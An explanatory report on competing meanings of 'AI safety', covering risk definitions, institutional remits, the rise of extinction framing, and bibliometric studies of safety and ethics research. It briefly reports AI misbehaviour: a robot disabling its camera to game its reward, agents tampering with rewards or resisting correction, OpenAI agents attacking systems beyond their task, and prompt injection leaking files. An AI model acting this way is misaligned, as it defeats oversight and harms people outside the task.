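# What Institutions Mean by AI Safety: Existential Risk and Consumer, Democratic and Human-Rights Harms

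## What do institutions mean by "AI safety"?

AI safety, in its widest sense, is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes laboratory research on how models behave, tests of new models around the time of their release, and rules about what companies and public bodies may do with them. Government institutes, regulators, human-rights bodies and university researchers all use the phrase, but for different harms. Some use it to mean stopping a future system from killing everyone or permanently taking control away from people, while others use it to mean making sure that a bank's software doesn't turn down a loan because of the applicant's race.

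### Hazard, harm and risk

Some of the confusion comes from the everyday words "hazard", "harm" and "risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". Harm is the damage itself, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

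Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, has an example from driverless cars. In the case that Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, describes, the hazard is that the car's software misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The harm would be the crash that follows, if one does follow. Plenty of misread signs hurt nobody, because the road is empty or a human brakes in time. In technical usage, Habli writes, risk is a product:

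risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

Multiplying likelihood by severity therefore gives the same risk, 0.1 expected injuries, for a fault with a 1-in-100 chance of injuring ten people and a fault with a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring a thousand. Many people would not treat those two faults alike, and the calculation is much less reliable when nobody can measure the likelihood, as with human extinction. Habli warns that risk is "not an objective truth to be discovered and calculated", since engineers often can't determine the quality of the training data or how people will actually use the tool. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which is a looser word than "product".

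Specialists also confuse harms with hazards. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. The institute also notes that an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report described another group's list of harms as a list of hazards. The confusion matters when people count cases, because it mixes what has happened with what might happen. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls an event that led to harm an incident and an event that could lead to harm a hazard. Its list of harms includes human rights violations alongside injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property, communities or the environment.

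### The harms that institutions count

Five terms cover most of what the various bodies worry about.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future | An AI system slips out of everyone's control and nobody ever regains it |
| Catastrophic risk | A risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that need not threaten humanity's survival | A terrorist group follows a model's laboratory advice to make and release a pathogen |
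| Consumer harm | Injury, financial loss or deception that people suffer when they use or buy an AI product | A companion chatbot agrees with a vulnerable user that he should stop taking his medication |
| Democratic harm | Damage to elections, public debate, accountable government or the distribution of political power | A fake recording of a candidate spreads the night before a vote |
| Human-rights harm | Interference with a legally protected right, such as privacy, equality or an effective remedy | Police arrest the wrong man on the strength of a face-recognition match |

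"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how big a harm is, while "consumer", "democratic" and "human-rights" describe what it damages, so one event can fall under several headings. For example, an AI system that helped a ruler rig every future election would cause democratic and human-rights harm, and that harm would also be existential if nobody could ever undo it.

Some documents cover nearly all of these concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its research agenda includes child safety, mental health and consumer protection alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. One consumer problem it lists is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users even when their beliefs are harming them.

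The term "systemic risk" is also confusing because it has two official meanings. In the AI Act, it is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects that can spread at scale. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is a risk that results from the widespread use of general-purpose AI across society and the economy, such as lost jobs or people's declining ability to think for themselves. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, but the Report classes that danger as "malicious use". The Report notes the difference in a footnote.

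### Three conceptions of the field

Vocabulary aside, people also disagree about what kind of work deserves the name. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three conceptions of the field. (Which of them is best is a separate argument, with its own section later.)

On what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from the development and use of AI systems. Work on biased hiring software counts, and so does work on machines that might one day resist human control. They place questions of power and justice largely outside AI safety, because these are not mainly about reducing harm. Examples include whether a government may legitimately hand a decision to a machine, and compensation for someone whom an AI system has already wronged.

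The Catastrophic Conception is much narrower. On this view, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, so a chatbot that leaks its users' private messages today is at best a side issue. As evidence that people think this way, the two philosophers cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events".

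Under the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers list the ways a system could go wrong, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes that reduce the total risk. Testing whether a model fails on unfamiliar inputs would qualify. A philosophical argument about whether intelligent machines would seek power would not, even though it concerns the possible end of humanity, and neither would a proposal to make developers get a licence before they train very large models.

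The definition people profess may differ from the one they apply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this difference with terms borrowed from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The *manifest* concept is the one people take themselves to be using, and the *operative* concept is the one that governs how they use the word. If a chess club's rules admit anybody who plays but its committee only ever accepts tournament players, the manifest criterion for membership is playing chess and the operative one is playing in tournaments.

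They claim that many AI safety researchers profess something like the Safety Conception but work as if a narrower one were true. One example is a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, which opens with the broad aim of making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial and then adds an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Another is a 2022 guide by Sam Bowman, who uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI is a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly every mental task. This evidence, which is mostly definitions and mission statements, shows pretty clearly that the narrow usage exists, but it can't show how much of the field's money or time follows it.

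The choice of word also has consequences for people outside the field. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people the police stop.

### Unacceptable to whom?

Safety engineers have their own definition of AI safety, which Habli words as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Nearly every word in it involves an unstated decision.

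"Freedom" is something engineers claim with a degree of confidence, not a guarantee that nothing can go wrong. They set out their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that other people can challenge. "Use" means that nobody can call a model safe in the abstract, because the same software may be fine for drafting emails and dangerous in a hospital.

The meaning of "harm" has been widening for years. System safety traditionally dealt with physical injury first and property damage second, and later included psychological and environmental damage. Habli accepts a wider list that includes discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, would add only psychological harm. Without dismissing the systemic harms that AI can reinforce across a society, they argue that current safety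 methods can't handle them.

The definition sets no threshold for what counts as "unacceptable", and Habli calls acceptability "a complex social notion not a technical one". An engineer can estimate that a system will fail once in 10,000 uses, but whether that is good enough depends on who bears the failures, who benefits, and what the alternative would have been. Habli argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take a real part in the decision. This leaves open whose judgment should prevail when a company finds a risk tolerable and its customers don't.

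### Who does the work, and with what powers

In practice, the answer depends heavily on which institution is looking. Four kinds matter most here.

A testing institute, often called an AI safety institute, is a state-backed body that examines advanced models and advises the government. It mainly uses capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things. It usually cannot ban products or issue fines.

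A regulator enforces a law and, depending on the statute, can demand documents, order a product off the market and impose fines. The AI Act's penalty provisions applied from 2 August 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

Human-rights bodies include national commissions, equality bodies and courts. People can bring complaints to them, but their powers vary a lot. A court can bind a government, while a commission can often only investigate and make recommendations.

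A research body may influence all the others through what it publishes, but it can't compel anybody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, is explicitly "not prescriptive about what should be done". The categories sometimes overlap. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the British government commissioned the Report, and that the Report's secretariat is within the UK AI Security Institute, a testing institute.

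Mandates and powers shape what each body counts as a risk, because officials can only act on what their law covers and so look for that. The AI Act, for example, is "a product safety legislation at heart", according to Smuha in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. Its first article, in the copy hosted by ETO, a technology observatory, begins with the functioning of the EU's internal market and then turns to the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Officials who apply such a law need a system, a company that supplies it and a purpose that the company intended. They will struggle with a harm that no single product causes, such as a slow loss of public trust in photographs.

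The law can also widen the range of harms that officials consider. Under the Act, an AI malfunction is a "serious incident" if it kills somebody, but also if it breaches a legal duty to protect fundamental rights. An engineer working from the older, physical idea of harm would probably not have grouped the two, but the Act requires regulators to do so.

Researchers also have remits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and its stated aim is to complement other work on the technology's broader social effects. If a body's list omits a harm, that is only weak evidence that its staff think the harm trivial, because the harm may fall outside their remit.

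### One chatbot, four examinations

In an invented example, a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing support. The supplier built it on a general-purpose language model. In the first year, 50,000 eligible people ask whether they qualify, and the chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 of them that they don't. That is an average error rate of 2 per cent, the only rate the office has looked at. But 5,000 of the 50,000 write in a minority language, and they receive 600 of the wrong answers. Their error rate is 12 per cent, compared with just under 1 per cent for everyone else.

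Staff at a testing institute would probably examine the underlying model and pay little attention to the office's version. They would try to get it to provide weapons instructions or help them break into a computer network. If the chatbot can open claimants' files, they might check whether hidden instructions in an uploaded document could make it leak those files. They would report their findings to the developer and the government. They would not test it on the rules on housing support, so the model could pass every test while the 1,000 wrong answers continued.

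A regulator under the AI Act would first ask which category the chatbot falls into. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer-service chatbots among the uses that face few or no rules beyond duties such as transparency. So an inspector might check only whether the website tells people they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot also ranked applications or decided who gets paid, the inspector would have to consider a stricter category. A breach could lead to a fine or an order to withdraw the system, but an error rate of 2 per cent might not count as a breach.

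Researchers would ask the office for the chat logs, draw a sample and compare the answers across languages. They are the most likely of the four to find the 12 per cent figure, and they could publish it, but they couldn't make the office fix the chatbot or pay anyone back.

A human-rights body would more likely begin with one person. Suppose a woman who wrote in the minority language went four months without support because the chatbot told her not to bother applying. Investigators would ask whether the office treated her worse because of her language, and the researchers' figure would help her there. They would also ask what happened to the private details she typed in and whether she could challenge the chatbot's answer. There may be no decision for her to appeal, because the chatbot only gave her advice and the office never formally refused her anything.

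## How did the public come to link AI safety with human extinction?

People feared that machines would overpower humans long before the term "AI safety" caught on in the 2010s. In a 1960 essay discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the catastrophe […] of the dominance of the machine", which he thought would come nearer as machines became more capable. Newspapers began using the term "AI safety" in earnest in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and some of the best-known people in the field began to talk publicly about extinction.

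### A more respectable name

David Krueger, an AI researcher who belongs to the community worried that AI might cause human extinction, says the community adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. In his account, its members wanted their worry to look legitimate, so they chose a term that also covered ordinary engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI and two American universities. Much of it concerns an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may learn to switch off its own camera. The paper argues that people can discuss such accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligent machines, but people like Krueger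 fear the same faults in a far more powerful system.

The broad name worked up to a point, since researchers could now work on AI safety without holding any view on extinction. Krueger saw this at the UK's AI Safety Institute, where he and Yarin Gal were the two research directors. Gal described his field as AI safety but didn't apply the phrase "AI existential safety" to himself. People who worried about extinction had popularised that term to get the narrow meaning back. Others had moved to "AI alignment", by which they meant stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with humanity's. Krueger thinks "AI safety" has since become shorthand for preventing extinction again, although people also use it for much else.

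This is one participant's recollection, and partly a guess at other people's motives. But the date fits *A genealogy of AI safety*, a catalogue of events in the field, which has few entries before 2012 or 2013 and quickly gains more between 2015 and 2017. Its author warns that the totals reflect how densely the catalogue covers each year, not how much work people did.

### The researchers who didn't call it safety

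Another group, which had little to do with the first, was studying the harms of AI in the same years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No program misjudged more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but one misjudged 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

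Buolamwini and Gebru presented the work at the first meeting of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now known as FAccT. It became the main conference for AI ethics, a field that studies the social effects of systems already in use. Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* there in 2021. They warned that large language models used a lot of energy, absorbed the prejudices of the web pages they learned from, and wrote so fluently that readers would think the models understood the text. By then Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the draft, and the dispute made the paper famous. She said Google had fired her, while the company said she had resigned.

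These researchers mostly wrote about such failures as matters of fairness, accountability and justice, not safety. Krueger recalls that some people on the other side grouped AI ethics with crash prevention as "short-term safety", even though the two fields were almost entirely separate. So when journalists and ministers looked for experts in "AI safety", the people who used that label for their work were disproportionately those concerned with extinction.

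### Money, forums and careers

The AI safety community had also grown. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how it grew. The paper treats it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and analyses four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

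Their main finding is that several overlapping communities had merged into one. The ideas that joined them were effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time; longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously to what people should do now; and the academic study of existential risk. They illustrate the process with a made-up computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her free time reading safety research posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that this community is shaping what companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

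Money sped this up. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that this funding led her and her co-authors to begin the study. Some of the grants went to computer science professors, who used them to buy out a term's teaching. According to Ahmed, they took the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. She also said that she and colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

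Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He gave no source for the figure in the interview, so it is best treated as a rough claim.

According to the student magazine 34th Street (2026), effective altruism once gave much of its attention to global poverty but came to regard AI as the worst existential risk. Berkey, an early member, told the magazine that on a longtermist view poverty becomes "a rounding error" compared with the threat of extinction. The same reasoning led the funder Coefficient Giving to put $40 million into pandemic research before COVID-19, and no AI company stood to gain from that research. This suggests that at least some of the donors were acting on an argument about extinction, even when they funded causes other than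 AI.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues explains fairly well how a small group came to have people it had trained in so many influential places. It explains less well why the group's view prevailed, because it deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community. Ethics researchers also have conferences, fellowships and sympathetic foundations, and without a comparison nobody can tell how unusual the safety community's methods were. Frazier (2024) takes the cautious position stated in his title, *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*.

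Funding alone also doesn't explain the timing well, because the great surge of public interest came after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved.

### Three letters and a summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies science communication, searched the news database Nexis for "AI safety" and found that English-language coverage "exploded" shortly afterwards. In *AI safety*, Nerlich (2024) adds that specialists were working on safety in medicine, finance and transport all along, but that it was the prominent experts who connected the subject with existential risk. Her search shows how fast the phrase spread but not what readers took it to mean, since it would have counted articles about hospital software as well as articles about human extinction.

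In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but also about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

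The first source the letter cited was *Stochastic Parrots*. In a reply later that month, its authors objected that the letter credited AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", when their paper had warned that such talk was itself harmful. They wanted governments to deal with the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that these harms came from choices people and corporations were making, and that the letter drew attention away from those choices toward an imagined machine.

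On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much shorter statement, a single sentence whose main clause was "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had suggested the format because he thought more people would agree to one sentence than to a long letter. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

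To attract so many signatures, the one-sentence statement had to leave out nearly everything the signatories disagreed about, such as how extinction would happen, how likely it is, and what anyone should do. That made "extinction" the obvious word for a headline. The *New York Times* went with "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the *Washington Post* described the risk as "on par with nukes". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said at the time that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too and that societies could manage several risks at once, but his comments didn't make the headlines.

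Sceptics soon objected. Some, including people at Human Rights Watch, argued that scientists should focus on known risks. Gebru criticised the emphasis on AI systems as agents when it came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". *The Atlantic* published an article titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and focused it on the most advanced AI models. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

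Marsh made the complaint at more length in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks automated decisions about things like welfare payments and credit scores. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, had defended the narrow agenda by saying that nobody else was doing in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh replied that plenty of well-resourced organisations were doing such work, often with connections to technology companies, and that a government should counterbalance people who already have money and attention. He noted that technology companies had spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a year, while one of the main funds for European civil-society groups working on AI spent roughly €2 million a year on advocacy for rights and democracy.

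Those two figures show who is richer. But the €113 million covers all of the industry's lobbying, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the companies spent on persuading people that AI might kill them.

Kamala Harris, the US vice president, used a broader meaning. In a speech on the first day of the summit, she defined AI safety to include threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, thought this was clever politics but doubted it changed much. Drawing on the then unpublished work of Ahmed and her colleagues, he suggested that "AI safety" was less a concept than a community, and that anyone who adopted the community's name would end up adopting some of its terms of debate.

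### The autumn of 2026

By the start of 2026, even some of the people who fear catastrophe, including Anthropic co-founder Amodei, regretted how the argument had sounded. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalled that at the height of the alarm in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He wrote that they used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. The blogger TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a false narrative and accused Amodei of belittling anyone who stated the danger more plainly than he did.

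The claim that AI could kill everyone returned in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. People repeated his statement that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post drew more than 125 million views.

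Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He gave this as his personal opinion and offered no calculation, so the number is mainly a sign of how worried he is.

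Hubinger also wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", explaining that today's systems might damage infrastructure but aren't clever enough to outwit humanity. These statements got much less attention. Both men fear a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

A few days later, Amodei (2026) made a slower, more managerial case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside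 evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek a wider deal.

Amodei distinguished this from the pause letter of 2023, which he said had made "little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is awkward for the earlier signatories, since it implies that the public learned to fear extinction from AI some years before researchers had systems useful for studying the problem.

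The rights advocates' answer had barely changed since Bletchley. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, complained that two weeks of warnings from the heads of laboratories had crowded out the question of what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They also argued that if people think of risk as something inside a model, the engineers who can examine its internals seem the obvious people to manage it, and questions about who decided to run a system, who suffered from it and who owes them a remedy "are pushed to the margins". They pointed out that the independent investigators of the July attack treated governance as outside their scope, even though their own report described several human decisions that had contributed to the attack.

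On the same day, *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* (Jaipragas, 2026) listed AI disasters for *Straits Times* readers, starting with mass unemployment and ending with "the ultimate fear: human extinction".

### Money, motive and news

Critics have long suspected that company leaders talk about extinction because it benefits their companies. Some argue that it attracts investors by making the product seem powerful enough to end the world. Others argue that it frightens governments into writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Chen reports a further criticism, that the talk distracts people from the companies' own stake in getting AI adopted everywhere.

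In 2026 the suspicion took a new form. The Breakthrough Journal describes a theory that executives want to slow down because they have spent enormous sums on a race that none of them can win. Critics could also point to the timing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering.

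Coxon probably gives the defenders their strongest evidence. He told Axios, as Mint reports, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. A publicity campaign would do the reverse, though nobody outside those private conversations can check his claim. Hubinger's reply is also hard to read as an advertisement, since he admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system.

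In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends himself by writing that he had worked on the risks of AI since 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and he links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This rules out the idea that he invented the worry to sell a product, but it doesn't show that commerce plays no part now. The same essay contains some evidence that it does. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that similar effects sometimes occur with customers and the media. A reputation for taking the danger seriously therefore has some value to the company, even if its leaders sincerely believe in it.

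Some of the harshest critics don't think money is the main explanation. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it, told Hendrix that profit is half of the explanation or less. Torres thinks the founders of the leading AI companies sincerely believe that superintelligence will bring either utopia or extinction, and that they started the companies because of this belief, which Torres considers dangerous. The profit theories are also weak because they seem to fit whatever the companies do. Their proponents say executives are hyping a product when they speed up and escaping their bills when they ask to slow down. Each explanation could be true at a different time, but a theory that predicts both isn't much help in deciding between them.

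Sincere alarm best explains where the claim came from. Wiener was alarmed in 1960, when he had nothing to sell, and many of the professors who signed in 2023 ran no AI company. Philanthropy supported the organisations and trained people who were ready to speak when reporters called, and the companies' commercial success gave their leaders a much bigger audience than philosophers usually get.

The habits of the news seem to be the main reason extinction displaced the other things these same people were saying. Marsh observed in 2023 that catastrophe appeals to journalists, and that even critical articles about the summit tended to repeat the picture of an unstoppable technology. The same thing happened three years later. Hendrycks had listed bias and misinformation, and Coxon had said that today's models can't kill everyone, but qualifications make poor headlines. IBTimes Australia wrote that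 the extinction line "is the one that traveled", in a story whose own headline warned that AI "Could Kill Us All by 2030".

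## Is the narrow image accurate, and does it push present harms aside?

Studies have found evidence against two common claims about AI safety in their simple form, though that evidence has bigger gaps than the studies' titles suggest. The first claim is that AI safety researchers work mainly on human extinction, an impression that the news in September 2026 could easily have given. The second, made by some critics, is that talk of extinction takes attention that people would otherwise give to fraud, biased software and lost jobs. Researchers tested the first claim by counting papers and the second by showing people headlines.

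### What safety papers are about

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to mention AI or machine learning, include a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and include a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or deletion. The search found 2,666 papers. They added 117 through snowball sampling, which involves following citations from a few influential works to others. One of their 11 starting points was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper with the cleaning robot.

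They then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or were relevant only to one narrow application. That left 383 papers, about one in seven, which they sorted into eight types of risk.

| Type of risk, most frequent first | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | The system makes mistakes because its data contain errors or odd cases |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't see how the system reaches its answers, so they miss violations |
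| System misspecification | The designers misunderstood what the system was for, or built it on the wrong model |
| Lack of control enforcement | The system's goals don't match people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error tries something harmful |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody deliberately feeds the system inputs or training data that make it fail |
| Non-stationary distributions | The world changes and stops resembling the training data |
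| Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites itself, tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The most common worry in this literature is therefore that a program will make mistakes because its data are messy, for example because the pictures it learned from were mislabeled. Papers that directly discuss existential risk belong to the least common type, along with other theoretical work on badly behaved agents. If each paper has only one type, at most 47 of the 383 belong to this one.

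The method biases the result towards breadth, though, because a search for "robust" will find a lot of work on noise and outliers. Statisticians have long used the word for techniques that still work when some of the data are wrong, and plenty of people use it without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. The review includes *A robust extreme learning machine framework for uncertain data classification* and a paper about "safe semi-supervised learning", where "safe" means roughly that extra unlabelled data won't make the program's predictions worse.

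The preference for peer review has a similar effect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed many preprints and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people who fear extinction do much of their arguing. Their search also stopped on the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review doesn't cover most research on AI agents built from language models.

The search terms also miss some work on present harms. A study of racial bias in face recognition would appear in the results only if its summary mentioned safety, robustness or alignment.

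It is also hard to tell from a paper's subject why somebody wrote it. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon's warning, was first author of a 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with a goal of its own. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discuss the paper under control enforcement, in the middle of the table. So fear of extinction probably motivated more of the 383 papers than the bottom row suggests.

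Even so, the review is strong evidence that peer-reviewed safety research up to late 2023 was mostly about other things, but much weaker evidence about the forums and company laboratories where many of the public warnings came from.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who each picked the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent.

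No single worry came close to a majority, and three of the top five are mainly democratic harms. The five-year limit does skew the answers toward nearer-term harms, since an expert who expects disaster in 2040 had no good way to say so.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't really about either subject.

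That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The two subjects were almost the same size, with 44.6 per cent of the papers matching only safety terms, 45.9 per cent only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent both.

Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by the terms in that author's papers. They then measured *homophily*, the tendency to work with similar people, as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. The share was 83.1 per cent. It would be about half if two camps of equal size chose co-authors at random.

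To rule out chance, they used two *null models*, artificial versions of the network without the pattern they were looking for. In one, they kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were. They made 1,000 random versions of each model. Homophily was higher in the real network than expected from these random versions.

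However, the shuffled network is too weak a baseline, because the papers that link authors also determine their labels. Suppose two doctoral students write two papers together, both about reward hacking, and publish nothing else. Those papers make them co-authors and give them both a safety label, so the pair automatically counts as evidence that safety researchers tend to work with each other. Shuffling the labels breaks this built-in connection, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only papers that the other hadn't worked on.

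The keywords are also a problem. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two people with much the same interest in how a credit-scoring program reaches its decisions could be placed in opposite camps because of the words they prefer. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in a paper on almost any subject.

When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety terms wrongly matched 41.3 per cent of the papers that should have been rejected, and the ethics terms 56 per cent. They therefore added the language model, whose decisions matched those of each of two human checkers in more than 90 per cent of 120 cases. But they used the model only to choose which papers to keep, and still assigned each paper to a camp by counting keywords.

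In the network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent are "mixed", meaning they work on both subjects, but the headline figure of 83.1 per cent does not seem to treat them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' are with other ethics authors. Those percentages fit the headline figure if the network has only two groups. For every 100 links within safety, there would be about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a group. The calculation therefore apparently either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to one group, and both choices hide the people most likely to connect the two.

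According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. The detailed results, however, rank authors, not papers, and measure the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of those chains. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, as they would in most sciences, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

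The distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Within five links, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent in a network with random labels. But the figure for pairs within ethics is only 15 per cent, so ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers. At seven links, the difference between pairs across the camps and pairs within them is no longer statistically significant.

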